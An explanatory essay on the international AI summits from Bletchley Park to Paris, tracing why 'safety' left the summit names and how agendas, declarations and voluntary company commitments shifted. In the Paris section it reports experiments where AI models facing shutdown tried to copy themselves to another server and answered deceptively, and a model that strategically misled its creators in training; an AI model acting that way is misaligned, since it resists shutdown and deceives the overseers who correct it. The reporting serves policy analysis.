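# Renaming the AI summits: from "safety" to "action" and after

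## Bletchley Park, 2023: the first summit and what "safety" meant in its name

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its Second World War codebreaking centre, and named it the AI Safety Summit. South Korea followed in May 2024 with the AI Seoul Summit, France in February 2025 with the AI Action Summit in Paris, and India in 2026 with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in 2027.

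Only the first summit had "safety" in its title. Fifteen months after Bletchley, the French organisers used "action" instead. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought the new name already showed the main change, which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described as a move from an exclusive focus on safety towards the adoption of AI. It is harder to establish whether the name itself had any effect, because of the way the series works.

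### How the series works

No treaty or charter founded the series, and it has no permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "an improvised sequence of summits" that relies heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. The host picks the label (the word in the official name that describes the summit's focus), writes the agenda, draws up the guest list and decides which concrete results to pursue, such as a fund, a coalition, an institution or a signed text. For Paris, President Emmanuel Macron put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, in charge of the preparations, and the organisers divided the programme into five themes. One was public-interest AI, their term for making AI data, tools and training widely available for social benefit.

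A new host can change the word in the summit's name, the topics and the guests all at once, so a difference between two summits may come from any of them. Velasco and colleagues proposed two ways to add continuity: a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next, and a "troika" in which the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. The host would still have kept the final say over deliverables.

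### Why the British government chose "safety"

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the summit on 7 June 2023 in a press release titled *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The title did not include the word "safety", but the opening lines did. The timing helps explain the emphasis on safety. In May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. A week before the announcement, dozens of leading experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity in ways comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons, and the government cited their warning.

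Alongside the warning, officials made a commercial case. They ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, valued the sector's contribution to the economy at £3.7 billion, and argued that leaving the European Union let the country act faster. Five days later Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told technology companies that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

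Sunak made his fullest argument a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He began with the dangers. AI might make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, help criminals with fraud and cyberattacks and, in the most extreme case, escape human control. He called loss of control unlikely and said some experts think it will never happen. But he said the consequences would be very serious, and that many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risk. Only those developers were testing the models, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest. Sunak did not want them "marking their own homework", and he argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

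He thought this called for testing rather than law. Britain would not "rush to regulate", and would instead set up the world's first AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models and study their risks. The plan no longer included the regulation he had spoken of in June, but it kept the economic motive. He said a country that led in safe AI would attract more of the new jobs and investment. The first host was therefore already promoting "safety" partly as a route to growth, before later hosts presented their own labels as a turn towards opportunity.

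### What the word covered

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which explained the summit's scope to the public, acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It proposed a very wide one, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect anyone from an individual to the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, economic or of other kinds. The definition therefore covers problems such as a biased hiring algorithm.

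The narrowing came afterwards, when the government chose the agenda. It decided to concentrate on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, along with a few specialised systems that might have dangerous abilities. Within that field it picked out two kinds of risk:

- misuse, for example when an AI model helps somebody carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack
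- loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

The UK government left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of jobs to national governments and existing international processes, which it thought could handle them best. It pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. At later summits, "AI safety" mostly kept the narrower sense of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, which came more from the UK's agenda than from its definition of the term.

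The programme also covered more than the two risks. On the first day participants split into eight roundtables, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, crime and inequality. The other four discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

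Participants in the misuse session judged that the best models of the time, GPT-4 and its equivalents, made attacks slightly easier for unsophisticated people. Those discussing loss of control concluded that current systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk. But they found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future systems, and raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development. Participants in the session on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called the dangers AI already posed to democracy and human rights "existential".

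### The declaration and the testing arrangements

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text on the opening day, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through intentional misuse or unintended problems of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also called it necessary and urgent to address human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. For frontier AI, they planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, including tools for safety testing. The governments imposed no duties on themselves and allowed national approaches to differ.

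To support the scientific task, they commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral AI. China had signed the declaration but did not take part in this session. The governments planned to build their own capacity to test models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society, and to share results where it was safe. The companies agreed to support independent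 evaluation of their next models.

These published commitments were voluntary, and some participants thought them insufficient. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants expected such commitments to eventually need a legal footing. It also records a suggestion that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Participants left these more ambitious ideas for later summits.

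### The objections

Two days before the meeting, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations, criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak. They called it a closed-door event, too focused on speculation about remote "existential risks" from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the harms they wanted on the agenda: algorithms that fire workers, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance, and pressure on artists and small businesses.

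Other critics objected to the concepts. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already criticised the term "frontier model" in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models away from regulation. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* reports that Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford who attended the summit, doubted the extreme scenarios, arguing that energy and water supplies limit them. Looking back in early 2025, she still considered the emphasis on existential risk a problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also argued then that this concern had displaced many others, and that much of the talk about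 existential harm gave policymakers nothing they could act on.

The most prominent challenge came from an ally, US Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's opening day. A White House official told reporters that one goal of the speech was "Defining AI Safety", according to a pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2023). In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that these harms were existential for the people who suffered them, and proposed that AI safety had to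 cover the "full spectrum of AI risk".

Her definition is very close to the broad one that British officials had already published, but she disputed the agenda. The letter's signatories also kept the word "safety", arguing that making AI "truly safe" meant dealing with present harms. Both she and the signatories wanted safety to cover more kinds of harm, and the signatories also wanted more of the people who suffer those harms to attend. Neither asked for a different name or a more optimistic summit.

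### The case for a narrow summit

Defenders of the British approach mainly said that other forums were addressing AI's wider social questions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, argued in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that Bletchley complemented this work at the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere. He thought its distinctive contribution was to take seriously the possibility that the leading companies would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. He had also told The Oxford Scientist in 2023 (*The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*) that attention to frontier AI must not detract from work on fairness, bias and privacy.

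There is also a practical argument for focusing the summit on advanced AI. In *The AI Summit Series*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Velasco observes that no other major forum had made advanced AI its main subject, while ministers and chief executives already had more AI events than they could attend. With a broad agenda, they would spread their attention thinly or neglect some topics. In the Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a summit solely on the safety of advanced AI can look preoccupied with the negative and push the technology's benefits aside.

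The charge of speculation fits loss of control much better than misuse, which requires no superhuman machine, only a model that gives useful help to the wrong person. Even on loss of control, Sunak had conceded that the event was unlikely and based his case on how bad it would be, so doubts about its likelihood weaken his argument without defeating it. The complaint about crowding out is harder to answer because it concerns political attention. Sending bias and jobs to the OECD or the Council of Europe fully answers it only if leaders care as much about what happens there. The division of labour also doesn't address the objections of trade unions and campaigners to the guest list. Around 150 representatives attended, some of them from civil society, but the government had deliberately kept the meeting small.

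### How France became a host

Fox News reported that leaders at Bletchley agreed on a follow-up in talks on the sidelines. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the hosts in her opening remarks on 1 November. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next in-person meeting a year later.

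The British side assumed that the name would carry over. In his closing speech, Sunak described Bletchley as the first of "a series of international safety summits". The UK government's official summary referred to "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France, and the press used the same name, as in The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). France itself had signed a declaration that referred to "future international AI Safety Summits".

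French officials were a little less definite. The presidency's spokesperson welcomed joint work on the risks of frontier models and said France would be happy to host "the next in person Summit", without calling it a safety summit. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, came closer to the British name. In the English version quoted by Fox News, he referred to the "Artificial Intelligence Security Summit" and said it was natural for France to host "the second edition of this summit". (French commonly uses one word, *sécurité*, for both safety and security.) Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, began his statement by describing AI as a lever for innovation and progress before turning to the security risks. France had agreed to host what was then called an AI safety summit, but no agreement from Bletchley required it to keep the word "safety".

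## Seoul, 2024: "safety" leaves the name but stays on the agenda

South Korea and Britain dropped "safety" from the name when they held the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. No other theme took its place until the French summit nine months later. Companies and governments still made safety promises in Seoul, and these were in some ways more detailed than those from Bletchley.

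### How the name changed

The Korean government used the British name for several months. A week after Bletchley, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT called itself co-host of the next AI Safety Summit, which would review progress since the first, in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). Later that month, Sunak and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, signed a partnership agreement, the UK government's *The Downing Street Accord* (2023), in which they promised to co-host "a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit".

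In mid-February 2024, the Korean ministry was still planning an AI Safety Summit for May, and it gathered more than 20 experts to help prepare. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms... Preparing for Safety Summit*, they discussed how to evaluate AI safety, what companies should do and the social risks of powerful models. The ministry also wanted an agenda that would help South Korea's AI industry grow.

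On 12 April, the British and South Korean governments both announced the event under its new name. The UK government published *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), and The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held* reported the South Korean presidential office's announcement. Neither government explained the name or said which of them had proposed it.

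Yoon came closest to giving a reason for the new name. He told the other leaders that he was hosting the summit "to expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity" (Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). The day before, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Yoon's office, had told reporters that he wanted participants to discuss AI's risks and its positive aspects "in a balanced manner", according to Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. Both men were explaining the agenda rather than the title. Officials may well have dropped "safety" because it no longer described the whole agenda, but that is an inference.

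The trade publication TechInformed noticed at the time that "safety" was missing from the name and offered two guesses as to why. One was the summit's wider scope. The other was that the British government might have been forced to change the name because London Tech Week already included an event called the AI Summit. The second guess is hard to believe, since keeping "safety" would have been the easiest way to tell the two events apart.

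National ambition may also have played a part. Yoon's science and technology chief, Park Sang-wook, told reporters that the summit would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Having Seoul in the title suits that aim, although Park did not make the connection. His argument resembles Sunak's commercial case for leading on safety.

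Seoul was still described as an AI safety summit after "safety" left its name. The British government's April announcement called it the latest "international summit on AI safety" and opened with a sentence about developing the technology safely. In the week of the summit, the Korean news portal Daum ran a story headlined *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. The hosts also kept the phrase in the title of the leaders' session, "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", which appears in the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

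### From one aim to three

The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three priorities that the hosts asked countries and companies to agree on: safety, innovation and inclusivity. On safety, participants would reaffirm their commitment and develop a roadmap. Innovation meant promoting new work within AI development, and inclusivity meant sharing AI's opportunities and benefits fairly. British officials gave safety more weight than the other two, and still expected the discussions to "focus on AI safety".

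Yoon argued for both additions to the agenda. He said that free and open research would give the world economy a new source of growth and help with problems such as climate change, and that everyone should benefit from AI, wherever they live and however much they earn. His government had already expressed these ideas in its Digital Bill of Rights, published in September 2023, whose five principles included safety, innovation and solidarity. At Bletchley, the Korean delegation had told other governments that it favoured minimal regulation so that the industry could grow.

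The first summit had already touched on these topics. In its summary, the UK government mentioned an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa, and recorded a discussion of how poorer countries could gain access to the technology. In Seoul these subjects became official aims of the meeting.

Korean officials also used "safety" more broadly than the British had. *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (Son, 2024) reports that an anonymous official treated deepfakes and false information as threats to freedom and democracy, and so as safety problems for the summit to address. Britain had left misinformation to other forums when it set the Bletchley agenda.

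The same official wanted the summit to help narrow the gap in AI between rich countries and the Global South. But the hosts invited no African, Latin American or South Asian government to the leaders' session. They invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of international organisations. They invited China only to the ministers' session. A Korean official said they had based the invitations mainly on who had attended Bletchley.

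On the first day the leaders agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and wanted international discussions of AI governance to include all three. They did not rank these goals or say what governments should do when two of them conflict, such as when a safety test would delay a product. In the next paragraphs, which are mostly about safety, they recognised the particular responsibility of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, took note of the new company commitments, and supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes.

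Ten countries, including France, and the European Union signed this text. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement by ministers, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### What the companies promised

The hosts also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed, although China had stayed out of the Bletchley session on testing.

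Each company promised to publish a safety framework for its most advanced models, and to do so by the French summit, a deadline that not all of them met. The framework had to cover several things:

- how the company measures the risks of its models, such as misuse by criminals or hostile groups
- the thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it
- what the company will do to keep its models below those thresholds.

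Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. This went further than the support for independent testing that companies had offered at Bletchley, because they now publicly accepted in advance that some results should stop them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists organisations that joined later, with additions up to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

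The main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so developers are still largely marking their own homework, in Sunak's phrase. The commitments are also voluntary. Maria Koskinen, a policy manager at the AI governance company Saidot, told TechInformed that they were "only as good as the organisations implementing them", though she expected them to set a precedent that other developers would follow.

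There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's safety institute that access. When Computer Weekly raised this with the British technology department and asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The missed promise from the first summit shows that commitments are much easier to publish than to check, though it does not prove that the companies would break the new ones.

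Governments intended to help set the risk thresholds rather than leave them entirely to the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they would settle the question in France. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), ministers recognised that a frontier model might become able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without help. Bletchley's participants had discussed this danger as loss of control, and the ministers now described it in terms of abilities that a laboratory could try to test for. They promised to work with companies on safeguards. China took part in that day's discussions in person.

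### The network of safety institutes

At Bletchley, only Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also said they would each create one, and the EU had suggested that the European Commission's AI Office could do the same work. Yoon wanted the Korean institute to be part of a global network.

The ten countries and the EU agreed to build such a network in an annex to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They planned to make their institutes' technical work compatible, so that a test in one country would be useful in another. They also intended to share what they learned about models' abilities, limits and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, and pool resources. They left most of the practical arrangements for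 later. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she would bring the institutes together near San Francisco later that year, according to Table.Media's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The leaders connected this work to the summit's wider aims. In the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published, they affirmed that safety is "a key element" of responsible AI innovation. This wording lets a government support safety research as part of its industrial policy, which helps explain why countries hoping to grow their AI sectors were willing to sign. (Britain and the United States later took "safety" out of their own institutes' names.)

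CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) considered the network one of the meeting's main achievements. In its account, Bletchley established the idea of a safety institute and Seoul turned it into an international effort. CSIS also saw some merit in the complaint that the new topics diluted what had set Bletchley apart from the many other diplomatic meetings on AI. Attendance and press coverage also fell, but CSIS thought that was to be expected of an event billed as a "mini summit", half of which took place online.

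### Britain's part in the result

Seoul shows that a summit can drop the word "safety" from its name and still produce specific safety pledges, though Britain co-hosted the meeting and may simply have carried over the Bletchley agenda. There is good evidence that it did. The British government appointed two senior figures to lead its preparations, including Sunak's AI adviser. The hosts asked companies to report on the promises they had made at Bletchley, and the leaders presented the statement on safety institutes as a continuation of Bletchley's testing session. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that Donelan, the technology secretary, credited the network to the "Bletchley effect".

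Governments other than Britain's also pushed for safety. Raimondo had her own plans for the network. South Korea's science ministry had raised safety evaluation in February, while still planning the summit under its old name, and Wang said on the eve of the summit that the leaders would focus more on risks and harmful side effects.

Safety was also on the agenda at the AI Global Forum, where the British were not in charge. The forum was the part of the programme that was most clearly South Korea's own. Yoon had proposed it at the United Nations in September 2023, before Bletchley took place, and his government held it in Seoul alongside the ministers' session. Companies there signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*, they promised to work more closely with safety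 institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content, for example through watermarks. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) credited South Korea with broadening the talks beyond safety, and the country evidently did so without pushing safety aside.

Britain and South Korea, the co-hosts, both wanted safety agreements. Britain had created the series for that purpose, and the leaders' guest list hardly changed from Bletchley. Because so much stayed the same, Seoul comes closer than any later summit to isolating the effect of the name, and dropping "safety" from it did not prevent the pledges. But we can't infer from Seoul what happens when a new host with different priorities removes the word.

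Britain did not co-host the next summit. By the time the ministers met in Seoul, France had named that summit the AI Action Summit, and officials told CSIS that safety would be one of its five topics.

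## Paris, 2025: why the organisers chose "action"

The name "AI Action Summit" appears to have entered official use on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced by the Australian government, the leaders who met online that day said they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". France was among the signatories. The leaders did not explain the name; the fullest explanation came two months later from Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy.

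### How the name came into use

In the months before Seoul, officials described the French summit in several ways. On 26 March, Bouverot told members of the French parliament that France would host the next "world AI summit", according to *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the official record from OPECST, the parliament's office for assessing science and technology. In April, the UK government counted the French meeting among the international summits on AI safety but gave it no title. In early May, the Chinese and French presidents agreed a joint declaration on AI and global governance (*中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明*), in which China offered to take part in the "AI summit" that France would hold in 2025.

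Usage was still mixed on 21 May. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government and South Korea announced that day, give the companies' deadline as the "AI Summit in France". A day later, the ministers in Seoul wrote "AI Action Summit" in their joint statement, and the UK government used the same name throughout its closing press release.

On 21 May, Macron joined the Seoul leaders by video from the Élysée Palace, where he also gave a speech to technology executives and politicians. Davies (2024), in *Macron announces new investments in tech*, reported that Macron called AI "an existential battle" for France and Europe and said their ability to create wealth would depend on it. Neither Davies nor the French government's press release about the meeting, *France 2030* (2024), which deals only with research, training and investment, mentioned the new name. The name therefore seems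 to have been introduced without publicity, in a text that several governments had negotiated, and it is unclear who proposed it.

Some French officials went on using the old name. On 18 July 2024 the economy ministry lent a civil servant, Vincent Divry, to the summit's secretariat as a part-time budget adviser. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024) calls the event the "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle 2025", the French equivalent of "AI Safety Summit". Officials may have copied an outdated title, but the order suggests that France had adopted the British name for its own paperwork before choosing "action". The new name would then have been a change from France's own earlier usage as well as from what Britain had expected.

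By the autumn the new name was routine in diplomacy. Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, used it in a joint declaration that the Government of Canada (2024) published on 26 September, in which they also promised to work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The French title differed slightly from the English one. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) called the meeting the "sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle", or summit *for* action on AI, which makes action the purpose of the meeting rather than its topic.

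In May 2024 a reader could easily have taken "action" as a promise to carry out what the first two summits had agreed, though Bouverot gave the word a different meaning. Most of the action that governments had then scheduled for Paris concerned safety. The ministers in Seoul wanted to "focus on actionable items". They hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the French summit and expected Bengio's full scientific report by then.

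### Bouverot's explanation

Bouverot is an engineer with a doctorate in AI who once ran the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's international association. While visiting Washington in July 2024, she gave an interview to Tammy Haddad for the Washington AI Network's podcast. The network released the episode on 25 July as *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024). The next day, Axios used the same theme in its headline, *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

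The French chose the name while Joe Biden was still president, and Bouverot told Haddad that she did not know who would win the election. Writers later quoted the interview as if it were new. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) called it "recent" on 5 February 2025, days before the summit and two weeks after Donald Trump had returned to the White House. A reader might wrongly conclude from this that the French had dropped "safety" to please the new American government.

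Haddad asked Bouverot about the change from "safety" to "action". She answered that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". The organisers therefore "wanted something else". They chose "action" because, after two summits, people should see that "you're not just meeting to meet".

Bouverot's frank remark about risk explains why the organisers dropped "safety". She was saying that they thought the word discouraged people, which is close to what critics of the change would later accuse them of. The wish for results does not explain the decision, because a safety summit can also produce results, such as shared tests, a verified commitment or an agreed risk threshold.

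Bouverot may also have had inclusion in mind. Haddad had said that AI would be less effective in society unless everyone believed it was for them. Bouverot agreed "completely", and Haddad then asked whether that was why the name had changed. Bouverot's reply began, "Well, safety, we also think". The "also" suggests that she was adding to the argument about inclusion rather than replacing it.

Much of the interview was about inclusion. Bouverot wanted to tell people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe that they could take part in AI even without an AI industry of their own, and that the conversation was not just "for the happy few". The summit would help them get computing power, data and practical training. This was public-interest AI, which she described as the main deliverable. She said that civil society groups, companies and governments had asked for such help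 wherever she went. The day before the interview, she had met representatives of Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and other countries at the United Nations.

She also thought frontier AI meant little to most people. If a summit discussed red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or frontier models, she asked, "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change. She wanted to move past the fear that all jobs would vanish within two years. She expected about 80 per cent of jobs to change, and wanted governments to share good practice on retraining and on negotiating with unions.

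Bouverot also complained about voluntary commitments. She credited the first two summits with securing them, but said that at some point one had to stop adding more and "move to concrete actions". Haddad pointed out that a voluntary commitment basically means nobody is checking. Bouverot agreed that without something firmer the public could only trust the companies. She proposed setting technical standards and publishing how well each company met them.

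Her plans for testing were similar. She wanted the safety institutes' work to continue and to become easier to understand, especially for countries that had no institute. Governments would keep national security tests secret, but other results, such as those on privacy or on how well a model handles Spanish or French, "absolutely should be open". She pointed to the public rankings of models on the Hugging Face platform. Such rankings would let outsiders check more than they could at Bletchley, where governments and companies had discussed testing in a small group. But her examples were mostly about quality and everyday harms, and governments would have kept secret the tests that matter most for misuse, such as whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

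The argument for "action" was serious, and it answered objections to Bletchley's small guest list, remote subject matter and unenforced promises. It was less clear what would replace the promises. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said that there were already many commitments for AI companies. Instead of seeking new ones, the organisers planned to make the existing ones compatible with each other and with regulation, which would have put little pressure on a company that had ignored its Seoul pledge.

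Besides equating "action" with adoption, analysts at CSIS thought Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity instead of risk management. Neuillé saw a shift towards growth. Bouverot had given neither explanation for the word itself, although both fit her wish to encourage people to take the initiative. A Council of the European Union document setting out the French plan is more even-handed. It describes a "double challenge" of grasping AI's full potential and ensuring that people develop and use it responsibly, and lists discrimination and malicious use among the problems.

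### "Science fiction" and loss of control

In early 2025 Bouverot was more dismissive of the risks that had dominated Bletchley. The Paris agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, and she defended the omission by saying, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said the British summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT and similar tools, and called it "a bit of a science fiction moment". She believed that global discussion of AI had since moved on to its tangible effects and denied that France had caused the change, though her government had picked a name in May 2024 that encouraged it.

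Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired OPECST, had already contrasted science fiction with action when he opened the March 2024 hearing. He hoped that better public knowledge of AI would leave people less in science fiction and more in action. By science fiction he meant fantasies of mass unemployment and of miraculous growth, and he did not mention loss of control. Bouverot heard the remark, but nothing connects it with the summit's name.

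Her claim about the evidence was already hard to defend when she made it. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, placed leading models in a fictional situation where they faced being shut down. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes gave deceptive answers when the researchers asked why. That month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research also found that a version of Claude strategically misled its creators during training. Researchers had set up these situations and no model escaped, so the experiments do not show that people were losing control of AI in practice, but they are evidence of behaviour that could lead to that. France had also signed the Seoul ministers' statement, with its warning about models that evade human oversight.

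The organisers did not have these results in May 2024. Their decision depended instead on how far governments should prepare for a danger that scientists disagree about. Bouverot wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Bengio argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a very serious danger before scientists agree about it. He supported the organisers' wish to spread AI's benefits more widely and saw no need to choose between that and attention to extreme risks.

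### What the French AI Commission had argued

Bouverot had worked out most of her position before she began organising the summit. In September 2023 the French government set up a commission of 15 experts on AI, which she chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion. Macron's office offered her the unpaid post of special envoy early the next year, while she was finishing its report. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) came out in March, two months before the summit's new name. (In the podcast Bouverot said that France had volunteered to host partly as a result of this report, but Britain had announced France as a host four months before it appeared.)

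The commission titled the first part of its report "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". In the summary, it treated existential risk briefly, writing that, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some", today's AI systems will not end humanity. Read strictly, that sentence agrees with what participants at Bletchley had concluded about the models of 2023. The two groups disagreed about future models. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the commission called existential risks hypothetical and argued that they should not drive policy.

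Some French critics found this careless. Their *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, an unfinished draft reply, calls the report unscientific and accuses the commission's members of disregarding the views of many AI experts without giving a reason.

The commission listed several risks, namely stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, breaches of intellectual property, cyberattacks and disinformation. Bouverot told parliament that people had noticed the dangers of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. But the danger the commission called "systemic" was the concentration of the technology in the hands of a few countries, companies or individuals.

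Aghion gave parliament an economic reason for this fear. He said computers and the internet had raised American growth in the late 1990s, but growth then stagnated because giants such as Google and Amazon discouraged innovative firms from entering the market. The same companies were now strong in AI, where a newcomer needs data and computing power that few others can supply. He argued that without a change in competition policy, Europe could lose much of the growth AI might bring.

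The commission also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI, with €500 million a year to pay for free and open AI services, independent research and innovations in fields such as health and the environment. Everyone investing in computing power would offer 1 per cent of it to developing countries. The commission called self-sufficiency an illusion and wanted France to use good AI systems wherever they came from while building up a European alternative.

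Pouget reads the commission as suggesting that talk of extreme risk helps to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to the companies that already dominate it. If safety duties cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, they favour the large one. This is a fair worry for a company that builds powerful models with much less money than its American rivals. It matters less for the many smaller firms that only use such models, since rules on frontier AI would mostly fall on the developers. Openness also carries a safety risk that the commission's summary does not address. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

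The commission also wanted a coalition of like-minded countries to found a World AI Organization, in which governments, companies and civil society would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The commission counted at least fifty existing international forums on AI and hoped to anchor their work "in concrete actions". When Bouverot presented the report in March, she described the coming summit as an opportunity to promote this kind of global governance.

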